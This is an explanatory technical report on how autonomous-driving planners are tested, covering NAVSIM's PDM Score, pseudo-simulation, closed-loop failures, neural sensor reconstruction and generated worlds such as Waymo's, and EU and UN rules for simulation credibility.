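*NAVSIM* (2024) presents a widely used test of this kind, built on nuPlan's recordings. The model receives images from eight cameras, laser data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right, all from one recorded moment. It may also use the preceding 1.5 seconds. It then plans a path for the next four seconds and gets no further input. The simulator has a simplified car follow that path while all other road users move as they did in the recording. The test is still open-loop, because the model never sees where its plan has taken the car.

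A four-second test keeps the simulation close to the recording. In the earlier example of two cars 24 metres apart, the replayed rear car reaches the braking front car just as the test ends. With a smaller gap it would arrive sooner, but NAVSIM, like nuPlan, does not penalise the planner when another car hits it from behind. As a side effect, the rear view hardly affects the score. A network with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while two networks with cameras all round scored 83.4 and 84.0.

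### The PDM Score

NAVSIM scores each plan with a formula named after the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve in the same scene. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes within a set time of hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 if the ride is smooth enough and 0 otherwise. Papers usually average the result over all scenes and multiply it by 100.

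A safe, smooth plan that covers 80% of the possible distance scores 11/12, or 0.92. The same plan scores 0.5 if its time to collision is too short. A planner that stays put at a green light scores 7/12, or 0.58, because progress is only one part of the average. nuPlan's closed-loop score would be zero for the same fault.

Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. Across the whole dataset, a car that simply keeps its speed and heading scores 79, against 91 for the human drivers. NAVSIM therefore excludes every scene in which that car scores above 80. It also excludes scenes in which the human scores below 80, which often results from labelling errors. In the remaining test set of roughly 12,000 scenes, called navtest, the constant-speed car scores about 21 and the human about 95. A network given the car's own motion and the route instruction, but no sensor data, scores 66, so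 a good score now requires sensor data.

The best models have since caught up with human drivers. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 95.5 on navtest, slightly above the human score of 94.8. Humans lose points almost only on progress, which the formula measures against a rule-based planner, so a score above theirs is weak evidence of better driving.

### Comparing short tests with longer drives

NAVSIM's developers checked the PDM Score against closed-loop driving in nuPlan. They ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenes. Each planner drove for 15 seconds among replayed traffic and made a new plan ten times a second. The PDM Score correlated better with the closed-loop results than nuPlan's distance-based open-loop score, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation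 of 0.83 between a closely related one-stage test and closed-loop results, using 83 planners and eight-second drives.

The agreement improved when the developers shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to four, and again when the planners replanned only twice a second. Both changes probably helped because they give errors less chance to build up. Replacing the replayed cars with ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model had little effect.

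Reactions may still matter despite this result. The main advantage of rule-based cars over replayed ones is that they brake for the car in front, which neither score rewards. The experiment also did not include learned traffic.

Both sides of the comparison are also closely related simulations. They use the same source of recordings, and the PDM Score is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score with minor changes. The correlation shows that one simulation can predict the results of another that takes more compute. Cao and colleagues explicitly make no claim about performance on real roads. All the planners in these comparisons received exact object positions instead of images, so the results may not hold for the camera-based models that NAVSIM was built to rank.

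Even with a correlation of 0.83, the typical error in predicting a closed-loop score is 56% of the standard deviation of those scores. If that standard deviation were 20 points, the error would be about 11 points. An error of that size is small enough to separate a constant-speed car from PDM-Closed, but too large to rank leading models that are two points apart.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* provides a more independent check by comparing published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated scenery and reactive traffic. The rank correlation across eight methods was 0.90. Older metrics based on distance error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with Bench2Drive results across a similar set of seven methods, which could easily be chance.

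Much of that agreement comes from the three weakest methods, which are in the same order on both tests. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the published figures give a rank correlation of only 0.60. The main exception is SafeDrive, which has the best collision score of the eight and ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this partly to caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving much more heavily, and partly to a "snowball effect". A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses very little on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. The rankings and correlations are approximate, because there are only eight methods and Bench2Drive scores vary by about five points from run to run.

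### Pseudo-simulation: views prepared in advance

Cao and colleagues developed pseudo-simulation to test how a planner performs when it is not where the human driver was, without the computation that a closed-loop simulation requires. The method is the basis of NAVSIM's second version. In its first stage, the planner makes a four-second plan from a recorded moment, as before, but the surrounding cars now follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

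For the second stage, the researchers reconstruct the scene from the recording before they test any planner. They render what the cameras would have shown from a grid of positions around the point the human reached after four seconds. The positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and five metres apart along the road. Each view comes with a heading and a recent history of motion from a similar human drive. The planner makes a new four-second plan from every view, on average 12 per scene.

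Views close to where the planner's first plan ended count the most. If $s_1$ is the score of the first plan and $s_2^i$ the score from view $i$, the combined score is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i = \frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x^i$ is the position of the view, $\hat{x}$ is the end of the first plan, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1.

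Suppose the first plan ends exactly at one of the prepared positions. If distances are measured in metres, the view from that position gets about 63% of the weight, and the views half a metre to either side get 18% each. Views a metre away have almost no influence, and those five metres ahead or behind have none. If the planner scores 0.9 on its first plan and 0.9 from each of the nearest views, the total is about 0.81. If it drives off the road when started half a metre to the right, the total drops to about 0.66. An ordinary NAVSIM test would give 0.9 in both cases.

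The second stage raised the correlation with nuPlan's eight-second reactive drives from 0.83 to 0.89. The second figure may be slightly too high, because Cao and colleagues chose the weighting and the way of combining the stages partly by how well each option correlated for these planners. The planner runs 13 times per scene instead of 80, and these runs can be done in parallel because none depends on another. With a quarter of the views, the correlation was still above 0.85. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computing, but every later test can reuse the images.

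Rendered images could lower the scores by confusing the planner. To check this, Cao and colleagues tested a camera-based model trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the original images, 61.0 on rendered images of the same moments and 44.2 on the second-stage views. Most of the drop seems to come from the new positions, although the second-stage views also show the scene four seconds later.

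Scores on navhard, the test's set of difficult scenes, leave much more room for improvement. DrivoR, a leading camera model, had 54.5 in March 2026, and *TerraTransfer++* reports 59.4. The scenes are harder and the test multiplies the scores from its two stages, so the gap from 95 does not directly measure how badly models recover.

### Planning a turn and driving one

A short test can miss failures that appear in closed loop. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 junction turns from three closed-loop simulators that generate camera images from reconstructed real scenes. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86–95% of their plans for turns on that benchmark succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models completed 36% of the turns on average, and none completed more than 68% on any simulator. The recorded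 human drives passed 88–100%.

Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with another vehicle. More often the car left the road or hit something beside it. Perfectly reactive vehicles around the car would therefore not have exposed most of these faults in a four-second test. The planner also has to continue from wherever its own steering has put the car.

The errors start small. Inside a junction, the path planned by one model, garage, strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached itself. Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to junctions that three models normally handled. When the rotation was in the direction to which each model was sensitive, the models failed 22 of 88 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure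 in 176 runs. Correcting the heading of each plan, typically by less than 2°, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with three when the same corrections were made in random directions.

The pass rates depend heavily on the simulator. UniAD, one of the six models, completed 57% of the turns on one simulator and 4% on another, and models generally did best on the simulator their developers had used. Gao and colleagues found that image artefacts did not explain the failures they studied, but a 36% pass rate in simulation still does not predict performance at real junctions.

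Pseudo-simulation might catch some of these faults, since it starts the car away from the human's path. *LaWanle* does not show whether it does. The paper lists scores near 90 for NAVSIM's second version, but these must come from single plans, because DrivoR has one of these scores and gets only 54.5 in the two-stage test.

The paper's training experiments give some reason for doubt. Gao and colleagues trained a model to return to its course after they pushed it off. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without this data. Yet it completed no more turns when it drove by itself on any of the three simulators. Training on situations the model had reached through its own driving worked better, raising its pass rate from 51% to 76% on the simulator used for training.

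A planner could therefore get better at handling the displacements in pseudo-simulation without driving better. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) raised navhard scores by up to 8.6 points by adding rendered off-course situations to the training data. They spaced these half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart along the road, as in the test. The training scenes differed from the test scenes, and navtest scores also rose by up to 2.9 points, so the models probably learned something general. It is unclear how much of the navhard gain would remain in closed-loop driving.

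An open-loop test can miss a weakness that shows up in a closed-loop test of the same short length. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compares DrivoR, which uses cameras, with two models that have none, on 14 NAVSIM scenes. DrivoR's lead was substantially larger in closed loop than in open loop. In the open-loop test, every model starts with the human driver's actual speed and acceleration, which give clues to what the human was about to do, whereas in closed loop those values soon come from the model's own driving.

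There is much less evidence about long negotiations, such as two drivers working out who goes first at a narrow gap. Four seconds is often too short to finish a negotiation, and the rule-based cars in the second stage of pseudo-simulation cannot negotiate. Gao and colleagues do not measure negotiation because they exclude turns that fail because another vehicle is at fault. SafeDrive's lower rank on Bench2Drive is consistent with a planner that waits too long for others, but it is one method in one simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence and recommends pairing them with a reactive closed-loop test.

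## Regenerated camera and lidar data: reconstruction and the Waymo World Model

Pseudo-simulation can prepare its camera views in advance because the planner starts only from known positions. In a longer closed-loop test, the car can reach positions that weren't known in advance. If the planner works from tracked objects, the simulator only has to recalculate their positions relative to the car. For an end-to-end model, the simulator has to generate the data that the car's cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would have recorded from the new position.

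The simulator has to reconstruct the street in three dimensions from the log or use a neural network to generate new footage, because shifting the recorded image sideways would not produce the correct view. If the car moves two metres to the left, a parked car ten metres ahead shifts by about 11° in the camera's view, but a building 100 metres ahead shifts by only about 1°. The move may also reveal a cyclist whom the parked car had hidden.

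### Fitting a street to one recording

Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, built an early simulator of the first kind. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, describe how it turns a single drive through a street into a scene that a tester can edit. To render an image, the simulator traces a ray from the camera through each pixel and samples points along it. A neural network gives each point $i$ an opacity $\alpha_i$ and an appearance $f_i$, and the simulator combines them:

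$$f = \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad D = \sum_i w_i t_i, \qquad w_i = \alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

The weight $w_i$ is large for a point that is opaque and has nothing opaque in front of it. The first sum gives the pixel's appearance, which a second network turns into a colour. The second sum gives the distance $D$ that a lidar beam would measure, where $t_i$ is the distance to each point. During fitting, the software compares the results with the recorded images and lidar measurements and adjusts the scene until they match.

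Suppose there is a wall 20 metres away, but the fitted scene also contains a faint haze at 10 metres with an opacity of 0.1. The haze gets a weight of 0.1 and the wall 0.9, so the simulated lidar measures 19 metres. If the recording car's sensors covered that line of sight, the fitting process removes the haze, because the log contains the correct colour and distance. Otherwise, the log has no data to correct the error. Reconstruction quality therefore falls as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path.

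Newer simulators mostly use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as many soft, semi-transparent blobs and projects them onto the image. It is fast but has the same weakness, because the blobs also have to match only the recorded views.

UniSim fits a separate model to the contents of each tracked box, because moving vehicles would smear across the street if they were modeled as part of it. The tester can then move that vehicle, remove it or add another. Recorded boxes contain errors, as nuPlan's do, so UniSim also adjusts the tracks during fitting. The recording often shows only one side of a vehicle, and UniSim fills in the rest using what it has learned from other vehicles and the assumption that vehicles are symmetrical.

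Yang and colleagues tested the system on eight-second scenes from San Francisco. No real images exist for a path that nobody drove, so they used FID, which measures how much a set of images differs in general appearance from real ones. FID was 74.7 when they shifted the path two metres sideways and 97.5 at three metres. A vehicle detector trained on real images had an accuracy score of 40.9 on real images, 40.2 on rendered images from the recorded path and 37.0 on rendered images from two metres to the side. Some of the last drop may not be due to rendering, since the detector had learned from images taken by cars driving in their lanes.

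### RealEngine and AlpaSim

*RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs only the background from the log, using nuPlan's recordings. The other vehicles are 3D models that artists made by hand or software built from photographs taken from all sides. Vehicles reconstructed from a driving log look good from the recorded angle but degrade close up, when a collision is most likely. The drawback of using separate models is that the vehicle in the test is no longer the one in the log, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it still does not blend fully into the scene.

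RealEngine offers three kinds of test. Other vehicles can follow the log, a tester can insert a vehicle that does something dangerous, or several vehicles can each run a copy of a driving model. In the third test, each copy reacts to images from its own position, but all the vehicles share the same driving habits, as in self-play. DiffusionDrive, a learned planner, avoided at-fault collisions in only 57.1% of cases in this third test. Even with replayed vehicles, its score fell from 69.5 in open loop to 61.3 in closed loop. That comparison covers only 14 scenes, but all four learned models scored lower in closed loop.

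NVIDIA released AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. The driving model, image renderer, traffic, vehicle controls and physics run as separate programs, so researchers can replace one and keep the rest. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which uses AlpaSim to test driving models, explains that the simulator checks for collisions and off-road driving with a map and a model of the ground, while the driving model receives rendered images. The simulator could therefore lower a driving model's score for crossing a kerb that was blurred in those images.

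A simulator can generate new images without making the traffic reactive. When NVIDIA launched AlpaSim, it planned to add traffic models such as CAT-K later. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a public challenge on AlpaSim in which the other road users still replay the log.

Cars in AlpaSim can also stray far beyond the distances in the UniSim test. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports maximum distances from the recorded path of 20.0 and 22.4 metres for two versions of a driving model on 100 scenes. One NVIDIA test protocol counts collisions and off-road driving only while the car is within four metres of that path. This keeps many bad images from affecting the results, but it also leaves out collisions and off-road driving that happen farther from the path.

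### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that generates sensor data instead of reconstructing it. The simulator is a world model, which here means a neural network that produces the next moments of a scene in response to actions. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. (Google has since announced a successor, Genie 4, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*.) Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data for Waymo's sensors as well as camera images. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant, which the company could not expect to record often.

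Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. Driving actions move the car along a chosen path, so a recorded event can continue on a different route. Scene layouts set the roads, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users. Text instructions change the weather or time of day, or describe a whole new scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Waymo says these simulations are the most realistic and factual because they come from real footage. However, a dashcam does not measure distance, so the model has to estimate all the lidar data.

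Waymo's main claim for testing is that the model stays realistic and consistent on new routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down. Its videos show that the model can produce convincing footage, but the announcement doesn't report how accurately the model places objects, how closely its lidar distances match real ones, or whether the driving software makes the same decisions on generated data as on real data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021), which introduced an earlier simulator, set a higher standard by requiring that simulation results predict what happens on the road.

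One of Waymo's proposed uses is to find out whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The answer depends on whether the other driver would have braked, which even perfect images cannot establish. Waymo's engineers can set that driver's behaviour, but Waymo does not explain in its announcement how they choose it or how the driver would respond to the new route.

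*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports measurements for a similar model, which replaces the image renderer in AlpaSim. The model starts from one real image per camera. At each step it also receives a text description, its own earlier frames and a simple drawing of the lanes and road users as they would appear from the car's new position. The network thus generates the appearance of road users whose positions are set by the simulator.

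NVIDIA's researchers recorded the paths that driving models took in AlpaSim, then rendered each path with both OmniDreams and the usual reconstruction. Near the original route, the two were about equally realistic. Farther away, the reconstruction quickly became less realistic, while the realism of the generated video changed much less. This supports Waymo's claim, although NVIDIA tested its own model rather than Waymo's. The realism measure compares the general look and movement of videos, so a convincing street with the wrong shopfronts could still score well.

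Generated video also gets worse as a run goes on. In another test, its difference from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. OmniDreams generates multi-camera video in blocks of about half a second, and neither the test car nor the traffic can change course within a block. This can delay reactions to sudden events, as with the learned drivers that replan only occasionally.

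### The same software on real and regenerated data

The fairest way to compare real and regenerated sensor data is to run the same model on both, using data from the same moment and position. Yang et al., Jiang et al. and Cao et al. did this with their own renderers. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a newer simulator, compares several renderers using UniAD.

| Renderer and software | What the test measured | Real data | Regenerated data |
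|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim, vehicle detector | Detection accuracy | 40.9 | 40.2 |
| Pseudo-simulation, camera model | Accuracy of its map of the surroundings | 46.0 | 37.6 |
| Pseudo-simulation, camera model | Planning score | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| RealEngine, TransFuser | Planning score | 81.18 | 80.56 |
| RealEngine, DiffusionDrive | Planning score | 80.75 | 81.07 |
| DecoupleGS, UniAD | Average position error | 0.76 m | 0.82 m |
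| RealEngine, UniAD | Average position error | 0.76 m | 1.15 m |

A model can behave differently and still get a similar score. In Cao and colleagues' test, the model's map of its surroundings became much less accurate, but its planning score hardly changed. Two different paths can both be safe and receive the same score. In Yang and colleagues' tests, detection accuracy hardly changed, but plans based on real and rendered images differed by 6.09 (presumably metres) after five seconds. Detection accuracy is an average over many vehicles, while a plan may depend on only one of them.

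Jiang and colleagues reported a difference of about 1% between real and simulated data, but they left out scenes that scored zero. The published averages imply that 12 of 14 scenes remained. If a rendering error made a planner crash, the scene would score zero, so this comparison may have excluded the errors that matter most.

*DecoupleGS* reports a much larger effect for RealEngine. UniAD's position error rose by half, and its shortest time to a possible collision fell from 3.5 to 2.4 seconds. The developers of a competing simulator ran this test with a different planner, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the result shows that a small effect on one planner is not good evidence of a small effect on another.

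These comparisons all use recorded positions, where reconstruction works best. Training the driving software to tolerate rendering errors can help. Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, used this approach to make perception models more robust to simulated data, and some of the models also performed better on real images. A company that does this has to use the retrained software on the road, or its simulation results will apply to a different version from the one its cars run.

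### Comparisons with real drives

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest published evidence that simulated driving can help predict road results. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, compared real drives with reconstructions of the same episodes, 138 at junctions and 75 on curves, using the same driving policy in both. The correlation between simulation and reality exceeded 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

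They then used simulation to improve an estimate from a small number of real drives:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

$F_i$ is a real measurement, $G_i$ is the simulated measurement for the same episode, and $G'_j$ is a measurement from an additional simulated episode. The factor $\beta$ is larger when simulation and reality agree more closely. If cars in the paired simulations come unusually close to others compared with those in the larger simulated set, the real drives were probably unusual too, and the formula corrects for this.

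Adding 781 simulated episodes reduced the variance of the estimated closest distance at junctions by 82.9%. Without simulation, the team would have needed 807 real episodes instead of 138 for the same precision. NVIDIA cites this result in its AlpaSim announcement as a reduction of up to 83%. That figure is the drop in one estimate's variance, not a measure of the simulator's accuracy.

The high correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because how close a car comes to others depends heavily on the street and the traffic. If the simulator reproduced both from the log, and the same driving policy took roughly the same path, the measurements would be similar even with mediocre images. The test does not show what happens when new software takes another path. Luo and colleagues also limit their method to average performance and do not claim that it captures rare crashes. In a separate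 test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, so simulation hardly helped.

Sensor data is only one source of error. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), based on tests with a small-scale vehicle, distinguishes errors in what a vehicle perceives from errors in how it moves. Better images do not correct errors in movement. RealEngine's simulated car, for instance, has no tyre or suspension model and does not account for icy roads.

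Comparing the vehicle's real path with its simulated path can catch both kinds of error. Waabi recommends doing this with simulations that recreate real drives as exactly as possible. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company starts its simulator from a recorded moment, lets the virtual truck drive on and measures how far it diverges from the real one. Waabi claims an average realism score of 99.7%, but that average could still include a few large errors in the situations that matter most for safety.

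NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for OmniDreams, that it represents the real world faithfully enough to evaluate driving models. What its researchers call direct evidence is a test of four driving models on 501 scenes, in which generated and reconstructed images gave the same ranking by collisions and off-road driving. But the test compares two simulators and counts only incidents within four metres of the recorded path. Three of the four entries were also the same model with four, two and one cameras, and more cameras gave better results each time, as one would expect anyway.

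### Blurred evidence and plausible inventions

Suppose a parked van hides a side street in the log, and the new software takes a path from which the street should be visible. A reconstruction may show a blur or a hole there, which may cause the planner to make mistakes, but an engineer can see that something is missing. The generator may show a clear street, either empty or with a cyclist about to emerge, and this may look normal even though nothing in the log supports it.

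A generator can also contradict what the log recorded. OmniDreams receives the first real images, the map and the tracked road users, but no later camera images. If the real car filmed a fallen branch blocking the road ten seconds into the drive, and the branch was not in the first images or the text description, the model would have no information about it. The generated road could then be clear, and a planner that failed to notice branches would pass the test.

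The researchers also found that an unusual object often looked distorted or moved inconsistently when they added it to the first image but not to the simulator's list of road users. They trained another version that infers how such objects move, which produced more natural motion in their examples. But when the image generator also chooses a road user's movements, natural motion is not evidence that a real person or animal would react that way.

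Some systems combine the two approaches. RealEngine uses a video generator to improve views up to three metres from the recorded path, and NVIDIA has trained a version of OmniDreams to repair reconstructed images. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulator that begins with a recorded segment and then generates new camera images as the car drives on. This keeps more of the log but makes it harder for a tester to tell which details came from the recording.

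Generated worlds are most useful for finding possible faults. If a planner drives into a simulated elephant, engineers can investigate whether the planner or the images caused the collision. A successful drive is harder to interpret, because the generator may have left out something that would have caused a failure. For a specific event on the road, reconstruction gives stronger evidence as long as the simulated path stays near the recorded one. Engineers could test both methods by recording a street from two cars in neighbouring lanes, regenerating one car's view from the other's log, and comparing the driving software's decisions on the real and simulated data.

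## What European and United Nations rules ask of simulation evidence

Before selling a new type of vehicle in the European Union, a manufacturer needs permission from an approval authority. For driverless vehicles, it can support its application with simulated tests, under conditions set by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is greater overall than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulator is credible, and the result of the credibility assessment determines which uses of the simulator can count toward approval.

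### What the manufacturer has to document

The manufacturer submits a "simulation handbook" with the simulator's results. The manufacturer has to keep every version of the simulator that produced results for approval and be able to trace each result to its version and settings. If the simulator uses randomness, as it does when learned driver models sample their next move, the manufacturer reports how much the results vary and must be able to repeat any run exactly. It also documents the data it used to calibrate and check its models.

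The assessment also covers staff competence. The manufacturer explains why it trusts the people who check the simulator and those who run the tests, using the quality-management standard ISO 9001 or a similar standard. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment of its staff with its own.

The technical part distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks that the program computes its models correctly, without coding errors or large rounding errors. It includes a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs slightly to find which affect the result most. Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer may compare how often the sensors detect an object, how positions and speeds change over time, or when the car starts to brake.

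The manufacturer defines how closely simulation and reality must agree, because the regulation sets no numerical threshold. The manufacturer also justifies this tolerance for the purpose of the test and then shows that the simulator meets it.

The manufacturer has to validate the simulator on enough scenarios to show that it will perform the same way in others. Simulated traffic may not meet this requirement, since the learned drivers in ReactSim-Bench caused far more collisions around a deviating test vehicle than when one model controlled every actor.

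The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in its input data, model parameters and model structure, and work out how much that uncertainty could change the results. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer adds a safety margin. For model structure, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. For traffic, that could mean running the same tests once among rule-based cars and once among learned ones, as in the nuPlan experiments.

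Whether a model needs the full assessment depends on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The authority must assess the documentation and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. After approval, the manufacturer reports every year on the vehicles' performance and must show that it is consistent with the safety assessment made before they went on sale. These reports could reveal that the simulator's results were too optimistic, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

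### No separate standard for simulated drivers

The simulation rules, in Part 4 of the regulation's third annex, hardly mention the behaviour of other road users. They list "road user interaction", the road network and the weather as examples of what an environment model may contain. The manufacturer can validate one or more parts of the simulator, or the whole system, depending on its purpose. Part 4 does not explicitly require manufacturers to validate reactive drivers separately, and it specifies neither a dataset of human reactions nor a tolerance for errors in simulated ones.

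The general requirements probably still apply. A model of the following driver can determine whether sudden braking ends in a collision, so it would be hard to argue that its influence is too small to need assessment. But the regulation leaves room for two authorities to ask for quite different evidence.

The regulation's definitions of open-loop and closed-loop testing do not distinguish the test vehicle's freedom to move from the traffic's ability to react, so a simulation in which the test vehicle moves freely among replayed cars fits neither definition well. Part 4 does not require manufacturers to use closed-loop tests.

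Track tests cannot fill this gap. The regulation separately lists tests of the vehicle itself, many using dummy cars, motorcycles or pedestrians. These can show whether the simulated car brakes and detects objects as the real one does. But a dummy moves as the tester planned, so it provides no data on how a human driver would respond. For that, the manufacturer needs recordings of real traffic or driving-simulator experiments like those Schumann and colleagues used for Waymo's Reference Driver.

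Guidance for individual parts of a simulator is starting to appear. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) covers models of the car's sensors and anticipates similar documents for the rest of the simulator. A handbook for traffic models would be a good place to define what counts as a realistic reaction.

### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations has similar rules. According to the software company Siemens, the UN's 2023 guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023), has a credibility framework that covers the models, the simulation environment and the management of both. The UN rules for driver assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for the car, have their own annex on the credibility of simulation.

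In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

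The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country can opt out of applying it.

The UN rules give manufacturers considerable freedom. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is the manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft puts significant weight on the credibility of testing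 and does not rely on explicit performance metrics.

UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The most specific account comes from *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, a simulation vendor with a commercial interest in the rules. It says manufacturers must describe what their simulators can be used for, along with their limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. These requirements are close to the EU's existing ones. Given the drafters' general approach, a fixed numerical tolerance for simulated drivers seems unlikely.

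Assessors can check the manufacturer's tests by running their own, which is known as confirmatory testing. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow confirmatory testing in simulation, within the simulator's known capabilities. This would help assessors try new scenarios, but if they use the manufacturer's simulator and its simulated drivers give way too readily, the confirmatory tests will have the same fault. The guidance on these points was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) listed further revisions for September.

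The June vote alone did not impose these rules on American manufacturers, who certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of asking an authority for approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process to bring all or part of a global regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so gives notice and explains why.

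In that January notice, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft's technical merit, its effect on innovation and any conflicts with existing federal standards. The draft covers the testing environment a manufacturer used to show its system is safe, so adopting it in full would bring simulation into the federal rules. NHTSA did not commit to adopting the draft, and asked for comments partly to decide how its position on it should relate to future American rules.

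### Ten thousand simulated cut-ins

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its software avoided a collision in each of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. Under the EU rules, an assessor could ask for the following evidence.

| Question about the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which simulator produced the results? | The stored version, its settings and a way to repeat any run |
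| Which cut-ins did the manufacturer simulate? | The range of gaps, speeds and sideways movements, and how often each occurred |
| Does the simulated car brake like the real one? | Speeds, distances and braking times from the same cut-ins on a track |
| Do the simulated sensors detect the other car at the right time? | Detection times on real and simulated data |
| Which inputs affect the result most? | A sensitivity analysis, for instance of road grip and braking delay |
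| Do the simulated drivers cut in as people do? | A comparison with recorded human cut-ins, and results from a second traffic model |
| How uncertain is the result? | The variation between runs, the combined effect of known errors, and a safety margin |

Part 4 supports most of these demands directly. The question about simulated drivers depends on how the assessor interprets the general requirements.

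If the runs are independent, zero collisions in 10,000 cut-ins means with 95% confidence that the collision rate in the simulation is below about 3 in 10,000. But most of the cut-ins may have been easy. If only 50 were tight, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% for the collision rate in tight cut-ins. The EU's cut-in test has to include situations in which a collision cannot be avoided, so a result with no collisions should also make the assessor suspect that the manufacturer left the hardest cases out of the simulation.

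A small error in timing can change the result of a tight cut-in. Suppose the test vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when another car moves in 10 metres ahead at 15 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s. If the test vehicle starts to brake after 0.3 seconds, it has 7 metres left and needs a deceleration of

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

If it starts braking after 0.5 seconds, it has 5 metres left and must decelerate at 10 m/s², which is about the limit for a car on a dry road. A simulator that underestimates the combined delay of the sensors, software and brakes by 0.2 seconds could therefore show a safe stop where a real car would probably crash, and a track test can find this error.

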